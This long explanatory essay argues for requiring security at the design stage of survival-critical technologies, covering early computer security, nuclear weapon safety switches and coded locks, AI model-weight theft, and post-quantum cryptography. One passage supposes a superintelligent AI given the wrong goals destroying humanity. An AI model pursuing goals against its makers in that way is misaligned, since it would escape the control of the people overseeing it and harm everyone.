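# Requiring security at the design stage for technologies that human survival depends on

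## What it means to require security at the design stage

A design-phase security requirement is a binding or voluntary rule on protection against deliberate attack that a technology must meet before anyone builds or sells it. The alternative is a retrofit, a security measure added to a system already designed, built or in use. The preference for security at the design stage is about as old as shared computing. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) told the US Air Force that a retrofit had "little chance" of making a system secure unless its designers had included security from the start. Anderson was a consultant reporting the work of a panel from universities, industry and the National Security Agency. The panel's reasons are still much of the case for what engineers now call secure by design, the practice of making protection against attack part of a system's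 structure.

The military had long protected its computers by isolating them. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) explained that this was no longer enough because many people now used one machine at the same time, some of them from distant terminals. The task force that wrote it, chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, concluded that satisfactory controls were a system design problem in their own right. It also thought that existing technology could provide them for a closed group of users who all held security clearances. But the Air Force wanted people with different clearances, or none, to write and run programs on machines that also held secret files. Anderson's panel thought that solving this problem might cut the cost of running such systems by 20 to 40 percent.

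### Why patches were not enough

The panel traced the problem to designers' assumption that commercial operating systems would run in a benign environment, where any apparent violation was an accident. The designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for the businesses that bought most of the machines. They therefore built controls to limit the effects of accidents, and nobody had worked out which parts of the system needed controls against an attacker. A patch closes one known hole, but without a complete account of where controls are needed, nobody can tell when the patching is finished.

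Anderson's example was the Honeywell 635 computer, which had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. This control was sound, but a program that needed to read a file or print a page had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the check suspended. An attacker could try to get GCOS III to do what the attacker's own program could not. Several teams had already broken in, and searching for every way to do so was hopeless because GCOS III and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

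The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for analysts to test completely. These conditions help explain why late additions fail. Routing every access through a small core depends on how the whole system fits together, so giving GCOS III such a core would have meant rebuilding most of that system.

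Testing could not make up for the missing structure either. Every "tiger team" the Air Force knew of, a group of specialists who attacked a system to expose its flaws, had succeeded. The panel drew little comfort from repairing the flaws these teams found, because a team could miss others, and even a team that found none would not show whether the system was secure.

These conclusions were expert judgment backed by a series of successful break-ins; measurements of the cost of late fixes came later. The panel did accept that an existing Honeywell machine could host a secure query system, provided that users could only send queries and the query program checked every reference to the database. It also thought the most promising base for a new secure system was a machine like Multics, whose designers had already built in control over memory references, partly for reasons unrelated to security.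 A retrofit therefore had better prospects where the owner could restrict the system's purpose or where the right structure already existed.

### Accidents and attacks

Safety here means protection against accidents, and security means protection against people who want the system to fail. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) recounts failures of both in the history of nuclear weapons. The safety failure was the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. Physicists had calculated a yield of about 6 megatons, assuming that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. The other contributed more, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The security failure came a decade earlier, when spies inside the Manhattan Project passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which better physics would not have prevented.

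Security differs from protection against accidents because attackers look for weak spots. An engineer may reasonably tolerate a fault that appears only under a one-in-a-billion combination of inputs, but an attacker who learns of the combination will supply it every time. Security faults are also harder to notice than a fault like a weak joint in a bridge, which may creak for years before the bridge falls. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that normal use will not reveal an unwanted path into a system, since normal users do not try improper paths. A computer with such a path therefore works perfectly until somebody uses it.

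### From a threat to a test

Designers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, with what resources and for what purpose. In Anderson's approach, designers first identify the threats, then draw up a conceptual design that demonstrably counters them, and then show at each stage of building that the real system follows that design.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on brain-computer interfaces, devices that can translate brain signals into speech, text or commands. In one, an attacker in the supply chain could replace a device's firmware (the low-level software embedded in its hardware) with a version containing a secret way in before it reaches the patient. A factory reset would not remove the altered firmware. The corresponding requirement is that the device must accept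 only firmware that a verified party has cryptographically signed.

To meet that requirement, the design must include something that checks the signature before any other software runs and that an attacker cannot alter. Designers often use a root of trust, a small component, normally hardware, that must work correctly for the rest of the system to be secure. Here it could be a short start-up program and the manufacturer's public key, both stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Testers can then check that the device refuses an unsigned copy of the firmware, a copy with one byte changed after signing, and a copy signed with the wrong key.

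The protection a device needs depends on the attacker. A signature check is useless against someone who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key or who listens to the device's stray radio emissions. Bagley and colleagues note that researchers have used such emissions to recover cryptographic keys from several meters away with consumer-grade equipment. Requiring only that a product "be secure" therefore gives a designer little to work with.

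The example also shows why timing matters. A manufacturer that left out the check could add it later in an update, but the firmware already on the device would have to install that update, and that firmware could be the attacker's. Bagley and colleagues make a similar point about Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors that save time by guessing which instructions will come next. The guessing was part of the hardware design, and they warn that software fixes alone are often incomplete for such flaws.

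### Eight principles from 1975

Threat models differ from system to system, but some habits of design help against many threats. Saltzer and Schroeder, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed eight:

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design as small and simple as possible.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object.
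- **Open design:** rely on secret keys or passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- **Separation of privilege:** where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- **Least privilege:** give each program and user only the powers that the job needs.
- **Least common mechanism:** have users share as little of the protection machinery as possible.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make the protection easy enough that people use it correctly.

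Some of these principles have counterparts outside computing. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated separation of privilege with the system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command. They acknowledged that open design was the disputed principle, and that people used to military security often preferred to keep a design secret as an added protection, because secrecy makes an attack more expensive and raises the attacker's risk of detection.

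The list has lasted well enough that *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of lecture slides for a computer security course, reproduces a page of the 1975 article. The article claims less for the list than later admirers sometimes do. It says that no complete method yet existed for building large general-purpose systems without security flaws, and that attackers had found ways around the controls even in systems designed with security as an important objective. It attributes this difficulty to the negative character of the goal, since a designer can demonstrate that a system does something, but it is much harder to demonstrate that nobody can make it do anything else. Early attention to security makes a secure system more likely and a convincing check possible, but it doesn't guarantee security.

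### Technologies that survival depends on

Most systems with poor security do limited damage, and their owners fix them after the first bad incident. That may not be good enough for survival-critical technologies, meaning those whose compromise could lead to human extinction or to a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The term is a convenient label, not a legal category. It covers technologies whose misuse or theft could cause such a catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons, and technologies that protect against one, such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. A compromised screening program harms nobody by itself, but it removes a barrier, perhaps without anyone noticing, while people continue to rely on it.

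One reason to treat these technologies differently is that people cannot learn from a catastrophe that nobody survives. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He argued that people's habits of managing danger come from trial and error with disasters that happened many times, among them epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents such as Bhopal. For existential risks, waiting for a break-in and then repairing the hole, the practice that Anderson's panel criticized, is unacceptable as well as unreliable. However, small failures often come before large ones, and engineers can learn a great deal from a stolen file or a dangerous order that slipped through. The argument therefore applies fully only where the first serious failure might leave no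 chance to try again.

Bostrom's 2019 paper adds a claim about timing: invention is like drawing balls from an urn, and no one can put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of glass and some metal. Secrecy would have failed eventually because others would have rediscovered the method, and by then the materials would have been in every house.

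Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the more general claim that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out forbidden acts, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

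"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" focuses mainly on preventive policing and global governance, and secure design is a modest tool by comparison. But Bostrom considers restricting access to materials and instruments a good way to reduce some threats, as long as the ingredients are not already everywhere. Security requirements are one such restriction. They can keep a weapon or a dangerous machine from people who should not have it, if a check can be added at some point in its manufacture or use. They do not restrain a government that sees an advantage in striking first with weapons it lawfully controls.

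AI companies may also have to defend against states. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, recalled a 2022 essay he wrote with Lennart Heim on this problem. They reasoned that if a state comes to see advanced AI as a strategic technology, as states once saw the atomic bomb, it will try to steal it whether or not the belief is correct, and a careless developer could then steal what a careful one had built. The target is very large and includes employees' laptops, cloud servers, suppliers, and staff whom an attacker can deceive or recruit. The Linux kernel, one component among many, has more than 20 million lines of code, while Anderson's panel had thought 300,000 instructions too many to analyze.

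In the talk, Ladish said that AI companies were "not yet there" but that the problem was solvable with work. Others who accept the reasoning doubt that any company can keep out the best-resourced states, and look to treaties or deterrence instead. The Manhattan Project supports their doubt, since it failed to keep its secrets under wartime conditions. According to Bostrom, the Soviet bomb project would have succeeded within another year or two even without its spies, so perfect secrecy would have done little more than delay it. But he thinks such delays can be valuable, because they let protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against, or at least shorten the gap.

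A company that skimps on security for an ordinary product risks its own customers and reputation, but with a survival-critical technology, nearly all of the loss would fall on people who never bought it. Bostrom offers a thought experiment in which a private action saves each person who takes it a fraction of a year's income, and civilization collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom suggests that the saving needed to tempt half the population may be less than 1 percent of a year's income. Rivalry makes the problem worse. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had calculated a 1 percent chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the matter, they might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. The commercial designers of Anderson's day faced much lower stakes, but they too built for the dangers their customers cared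 about. If designers behave this way when left alone, a voluntary standard will probably be weakest where outsiders have most to lose, which is the main argument for making the requirement binding.

### How strong the claim is in each case

Nuclear weapons bear directly on human survival, but the scale of their use matters. Bostrom counted an all-out war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk because nobody could be sure humanity would recover. He did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan. By the same measure, the theft or unauthorized use of a single bomb would be terrible, but humanity would survive it unless it set off the larger war.

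The link is also direct for engineered pathogens, though the feared weapon is hypothetical. The 2002 paper describes a virus with long latency, high virulence and high mortality. It cites as a warning Australian researchers who, while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The 2019 paper describes a scenario in which five moderately skilled people need a year to make an agent that could kill billions from one release. If such an agent is possible, controlling who can obtain the DNA for it directly affects human survival.

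Advanced AI also belongs in the direct group, though the path to catastrophe has more steps. In Bostrom's early scenario, a superintelligent machine destroys humanity because its makers gave it the wrong goals, which is a failure of safety. Security matters because theft could put a powerful system in the hands of people who are less careful about its goals or who intend harm. Protecting data centers, chips and models prevents such theft but does not reduce the danger from the developer's own mistakes.

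Human survival depends on cryptography indirectly, because other protections, including those around dangerous technologies, rely on it and could fail if it were broken. Survival does not depend on most connected consumer products, such as home cameras and routers, but they are relevant as a model of regulation because lawmakers have already had to decide how to make secure design a condition of selling them.

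Some scholars reject the extinction framing altogether. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the most influential definitions of existential risk rest on a particular set of unstated values. Under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe, and they doubt that many people would agree. They also warn of "response risk", the chance that fear of extinction leads to very harmful measures. The 2019 paper supports their concern, since it considers fitting everyone on Earth with a monitored camera and microphone. The sociologist Steve Fuller argued in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the death of a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than the death of all of it.

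Defining survival-critical technology by extinction and unrecoverable collapse, without including lost potential, avoids Cremer and Kemp's complaint about values but not their worry about overreaction. Fuller's objection weakens the case for secure design less. Bostrom set the threshold at 15 percent of the world's population because a disaster well short of extinction would justify drastic precautions. Requiring security in a DNA synthesizer or a missile is much less drastic than the precautions he had in mind.

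## Safety limits and coded locks in nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons must meet two conflicting demands. *Nuclear Surety*, a 2020 US Department of Defense handbook chapter, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Engineers call this the always/never problem. Each switch that stops a bomb from going off by mistake can also fail and prevent an authorized detonation. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) recounts that in the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that integrates US nuclear weapons, wanted to add safety switches to missile warheads, but the Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability.

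The United States eventually set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental explosion and ordered coded locks against unauthorized use. Designers could build the locks and the safety features needed to meet those limits into new weapons at modest cost. Adding them to weapons already in service was quick for some of the locks but very slow for the safety features.

### What the accidents revealed

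The crews of early US bombers carried the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use. Until then, a crash could set off the bomb's ordinary explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In 1957 sealed-pit weapons began to enter the stockpile, with the nuclear material permanently inside a shell of high explosive. These weapons were ready for immediate use and made missile warheads practical, because nobody can insert a capsule into a missile in flight. Without the separate capsule, only switches and similar components kept firing signals from reaching the explosive. Still, the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reproduces a 1958 briefing for President Eisenhower that put the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation so low that "it approaches zero".

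On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two multi-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out. The breakup pulled out safety pins and started the fuzing sequence in both. One bomb came down by parachute with little damage, and a single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching its explosives. The other fell freely and broke up. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also ruined the switch's contacts. Weaver adds that bombers had flown several times with such a switch already closed because of shorted wires or human error. The designers had relied on actions that only a crew was supposed to take, but the breakup of the aircraft caused several of them to happen without the crew.

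In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refueling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs exploded on impact and scattered plutonium, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, destroying all four of its bombs and contaminating the ice. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both showed that a crash could detonate a bomb's high explosive. Whether a nuclear explosion followed then depended on how the nuclear part responded. The day after the Thule crash, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air on continuous alert.

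In 1964, a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and burned. Its bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, concludes from this accident that designers who work from a list of expected accidents will always miss some.

### The limits of 1968

Officials had tried for a decade to decide how much risk was acceptable. One early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. According to Weaver, the study recommended limiting the yearly chance of such an explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs.

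By the mid-1960s, a typical safety requirement was a risk of one in a million, but it didn't specify whether that applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) explains why this worried Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee. If the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a national risk of about one in 100, which nobody in authority could accept.

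Walske's letter of March 14, 1968 supplied the units. It limits "the probability of a premature nuclear detonation" from component malfunctions before the weapon receives its prearm signal, the first step toward firing. The limit applies in "the absence of any input signals except for specified signals", such as those for monitoring. A memorandum the next month set the limit for one-point safety, which concerns a detonation that starts at a single point in the high explosive. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints both texts.

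| Condition | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 10⁹ | "per bomb (warhead) lifetime" |
| Abnormal environments, such as crashes and fires | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 10⁶ | "per warhead exposure or accident" |
| High explosive detonates at "any one point" | Nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT equivalent | 1 in 10⁶ | per such detonation |

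If each weapon has a one-in-a-billion risk of accidental detonation over its lifetime, a stockpile of 10,000 has a total risk of one in 100,000. The limit for accidents applies to the chance of detonation once an accident has happened, so nobody can meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

The letter defines normal environments as those in which the weapon must survive and work reliably. In abnormal environments, it "is not expected to retain full operational reliability". This eases the always/never problem a good deal, because designers can let a burning aircraft ruin the bomb on board, provided the bomb's parts fail in the right order.

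Designers at Los Alamos had allowed about one chance in 1,000 of a nuclear yield if the explosive went off at a particularly sensitive point. They then multiplied this by another one in 1,000 for the chance that an accident would start the explosion at exactly that point. The new wording of the one-point rule closed this loophole by applying the limit wherever the explosion starts. The memorandum adds that one-point safety "shall be inherent in the nuclear design" and that designers must achieve it without a separate safing device. The requirement must therefore be met at the design stage, because no later addition can satisfy it.

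### How to argue for one in a million

Nobody can measure such a figure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a device fails less than once in a million accidents, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and Wolfgang notes that far fewer weapons will ever exist. The accident record doesn't help much either. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear explosion. That record alone would rule out only a risk above roughly one in 11 per accident, and many of the 32 involved the old capsule bombs, which could hardly have produced a nuclear explosion anyway.

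Engineers instead divide the job among several subsystems, each of which they can test. If subsystem A fails in one accident in 1,000, and B fails in one in 1,000 of the accidents that defeat A, the chance that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The second factor is the difficult one because the same accident can damage both subsystems. If a fire hot enough to defeat A gives B a one-in-ten chance of failing, the product is one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The two subsystems therefore need different causes of failure. Sandia National Laboratories uses the term "assured safety" for a design whose features have independent causes of failure and whose safety case makes as few assumptions as possible about the accident.

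This argument can fail because independence becomes harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex, and because calculations can miss things. In its 1990 report, a House Armed Services Committee panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell said that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown some warheads to be riskier than the older two-dimensional ones had suggested. The panel considered it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a weapon met the limits. It still thought the limits were useful, because engineers can use the analysis to find the largest remaining risks.

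### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

After 1968 a new safety group at Sandia began burning and crushing weapon components to see what would happen. In fires, circuit boards melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact. A blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The group displayed the charred parts in a "burned board room" to managers and visiting Pentagon officials. By 1972 Sandia had a new approach, enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), which rests on three principles.

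The first is isolation. The parts that can set off the weapon sit inside an exclusion region, a closed metal barrier that keeps out lightning, current from the aircraft and other stray energy. Arming signals can enter only through a few small openings, each guarded by a special switch called a strong link. Anderson's reference monitor for computers has much the same structure. The 1990 panel judged that a single strong link could keep the chance of failure below 1 in 1,000 across a very broad range of accidents, which is why the design uses two.

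Incompatibility means that the signal that opens a strong link must be unlike anything an accident would produce. Many older switches responded to 28 volts of direct current, which a loose wire in a bomber could supply. The first strong link responds only to a "unique signal", a complex pattern that the weapon does not store and that arrives when the crew deliberately arms it. If the wrong pattern arrives, the link locks permanently in its safe position. The second strong link responds to physical conditions that match the weapon's flight, such as spin, so an accident would have to reproduce both the crew's signal and those conditions to open both links.

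The principle of inoperability covers accidents that destroy every barrier. A weak link is a component, such as a capacitor, that the weapon needs to detonate. It fails permanently at a temperature well below the one that would breach the barriers and strong links. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must melt long before the steel head does. Engineers have to make sure that the weak link fails first, but they don't have to predict how hot the fire will get.

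The hardware is small and mostly mechanical. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes strong links with tiny parts that workers assemble by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. The Drell panel called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive. The first weapon with ENDS, the B61-5 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977.

Even a weapon designed this way could lose protection when used with older equipment. The aging F-4 fighters that carried the B61-5 on alert in Europe could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground as late as possible. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link at loading, so the bombs were on alert with one of their two new safety features switched off.

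### Coded locks

The unique signal stops accidents because nature is very unlikely to produce it, but it does not show that the person sending it has the authority to do so. This security problem became urgent around 1960, when the United States was spreading nuclear weapons across NATO countries and assigning some of them to allied units. Members of Congress who toured the bases in December 1960 criticized the arrangements for American custody. National Security Archive records show that President Kennedy halted the dispersals until plans for locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might try to fire one.

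The lock came from safety research at Sandia, which had developed a switch for demolition charges. Because these charges never fly, a motion sensor would have nothing to detect, so the switch opened in response to a series of pulses instead. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, who traveled with the congressional group as its scientific adviser, saw that the same switch could keep a weapon unusable until someone in authority released the code. This became the permissive action link, or PAL.

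On May 29, 1962, Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a psychotic individual, satisfy the legal requirements for American control, prevent unauthorized use by US or allied troops in a crisis or in battle, and make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop the individual and would deter the troops, but could not fully protect against an organized group that had seized a weapon. A week later, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which was to put locks on all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those of American forces. The estimated cost was about $23 million, with installation complete by August 1964.

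Parts of the military resisted the coded locks. Stevens reports that some of the studies led by military officers concluded that guards and procedures were enough. The services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". Their practical worry was the "always" half of the problem, since a lock might break or the code might not arrive. Wiesner replied that the device was too simple to reduce reliability, and that in an emergency headquarters could restore the existing state of readiness by giving the code to the American custodian in the field. This concession made the locks easier to accept, but it left their value dependent on who held the codes. The worry about reliability had some basis, since the batteries and chargers for the early locks later gave trouble.

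The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave top priority to the NATO program for permissive action links (PALs). The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on Minuteman missiles in the United States until officials had considered a feasibility report. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) argues that the popular story that the Minuteman launch code was eight zeros for years confuses PALs with other systems for controlling use.

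Sandia kept the locks physically separate from the safety switches because a lock should open as soon as a valid order arrives, so that the force is ready, while a safety switch should hold until the weapon is irrevocably on its way. Wiesner also wanted an improved lock in the electronics of all future weapons, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist". For some older bombs that could not easily take the electromechanical lock, the 1962 plan provided only a stopgap, a combination lock over the arming socket.

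Submarines were the main exception. In 1990 the Drell panel found that the crew of a US Navy submarine received the order to launch a ballistic missile from outside, but needed no outside information to be physically able to launch it. The panel asked whether this should continue. Britain has also not used coded locks on its submarine missiles. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and if its crew needed a code, an attack that destroyed the government might also leave the fleet unable to launch.

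No number like Walske's exists for these locks. The Pentagon's 1984 safety standards require "positive measures" against deliberate unauthorized arming or launch, but they don't specify a probability of success. They probably couldn't, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from the behavior of people who want to defeat a lock.

### Older weapons in service

Walske had expected the new limits to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. He was nearly right about new designs, but thousands of older weapons remained. In the mid-1970s Sandia reviewed the stockpile and could not say how unsafe the weapons were, or how likely they were to detonate in some kinds of accident. According to the National Security Archive's summary of a 1987 Sandia history, senior officials took comfort from the absence of any accidental detonation and settled for more studies and gradual improvement.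 Sandia's engineers then named four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules air defense missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979. The same four weapons were still a concern in 1987, and the B53 stayed in service until 1997.

In 1985, a presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government had identified technical improvements in 1973 but had only begun modifying weapons in 1984. When the Drell panel reported in December 1990, 22 years after the limits were set and 13 years after the first bomb that met them, 52 percent of the stockpile had ENDS. Only 25 percent had insensitive high explosive, which is very unlikely to detonate in a crash or fire and so prevents the kind of contamination seen at Palomares. The panel concluded that most of the stockpile would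 need to be modified or retired.

The panel's most worrying example was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on runway alert. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the concern became public. The panel objected that the missile was still in the reserve stockpile and that crews would load it in a hurry in a crisis. The government had acted faster on nuclear artillery shells, which it modified soon after finding a serious fault.

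Some weapons lacked safety features even when new. In 1983 planners chose conventional explosive for the W88, a submarine warhead, although insensitive explosive was available. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so using it would have meant reducing the missile's range by about 10 percent, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or accepting a lower yield. The planners judged the safety gain insignificant because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. The warheads sit around a rocket motor whose propellant can also detonate, and by 1990 the panel was much less sure that a loading accident would be harmless.

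### One owner, two departments

Weaver describes the spread of ENDS as "slow and painful", even though nuclear weapons should be a favorable case for a fast security or safety retrofit. One government ordered, paid for and owned every weapon and knew where it was, and no customer could refuse an upgrade. But the Pentagon and the laboratories were both reluctant to pay for refitting nearly every weapon they had, so they mostly waited for new models to replace old ones, and kept the old weapons when the replacements came late.

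The single owner was really two departments. The Department of Energy and its predecessors designed the weapons for the Department of Defense. The Drell panel pointed out that the armed service using a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and that most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. No outside body licensed the weapons, as one does for civil reactors. The Department of Defense asked for safety improvements only so far as they were "consistent with cost and operational feasibility", which left room for delay. The panel wanted independent "red teams" to challenge each design, and wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe.

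The slower retrofits seem to have lacked the priority and ease of installation that helped the faster ones. Between 1959 and 1961, Sandia ran a crash program to supply motion-sensing safety switches for warheads bound for Europe, in kits that military crews could install on site. The NATO locks had a presidential order, their own budget and a deadline. Both devices could also be added to a finished weapon without rebuilding it, but insensitive explosive changes the warhead's size and weight, so in practice it has to wait for a new design.

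Critics have asked whether the later upgrades were worth the cost. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* calculated in 1995 that they bought several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal spending, and noted that no nuclear weapon was known to have injured anyone in an accident, with the possible exception of cleanup crews. Participants in a 2012 workshop of scientists and weapons experts were more concerned about cost, command and control, and cyberattack than about accidental detonation. These objections are fair for the stockpile after ENDS but weaker against the original requirement, because the absence of past explosions is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones, and because Sandia had warned as early as 1959 that other governments might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

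Cost still limits what designers can add. Weaver reports that the B61-12, a rebuilt version of the B61 bomb, received new strong links and weak links, but its managers set aside more substantial safety proposals because of their cost and development time. Engineers on the W76-1, a refitted submarine warhead, had to rediscover the reasons for earlier design choices because the laboratories had lost much of their experience after new weapon design stopped in the early 1990s. Production of the B61-12 ended in December 2024, and the first B61-13, a higher-yield bomb with the same safety features, followed in May 2025. The W88 still uses conventional explosive, the type chosen in 1983. Its latest refit replaced the aging charge with a new one of the same type.

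## Replacing public-key cryptography before quantum computers arrive

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up an encrypted connection over a line that anyone can tap. It also lets a computer check who wrote a message or a piece of software. Websites, bank payments, software updates and the network links inside AI data centers rely on it. Its common forms depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could.

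Governments are trying to replace the vulnerable schemes before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break them. The job is much bigger than refitting the nuclear stockpile, which had a single owner. Billions of devices use public-key cryptography, and many of their owners do not know it.

### Keys, signatures and Shor's algorithm

In ordinary (symmetric) encryption, both sides use the same key, so they must share it first. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in public in 1976. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice picks a secret number, 6, and sends Bob the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. Bob picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6 and Bob raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper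 who saw 23, 5, 8 and 19 would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. Trial and error solves that quickly here, but not when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Newer systems use much the same method with points on an elliptic curve, which allows shorter keys.

A digital signature uses a private key and a matching public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a number from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that number but cannot produce one for a different message. In RSA, the best-known scheme, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who could recover the primes could compute the private key and sign as its owner.

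The White House Office of Management and Budget told Congress in its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) that almost every cyber defense depends on some form of public-key cryptography. An attacker who could compute private keys could read intercepted traffic, log in as somebody else, or sign a malicious update that every device would accept as genuine. Signed firmware would then no longer protect a brain-computer interface.

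Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7. When divided by 15, they leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern has a period of 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the size of a common RSA key, an ordinary computer would never reach the end of the pattern.

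A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. It can compute the remainders for a vast number of powers in one combined state, but measuring that state would give only one of them at random. Before the measurement, Shor's algorithm makes the possible outcomes interfere so that most of the unhelpful ones cancel. The measurement gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period. A version of the same method finds Alice's secret number, so the algorithm breaks Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves as well as RSA. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut against symmetric encryption, which OMB left out of its migration plans for that reason.

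### Recording now, decrypting later

Encrypted data crosses many machines on its way through the internet, and anyone who controls one of them can copy the data and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says in a December 2026 advisory that adversaries already do this. Tsai (2026) quotes the advisory in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

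OMB listed some obstacles for the eavesdropper. Many systems change keys so often that breaking one would unlock only a little data. Storage costs money, and the eavesdropper has to guess what is worth keeping, because encrypted sports scores look the same as encrypted bank details. OMB thought these obstacles would only slow an advanced adversary.

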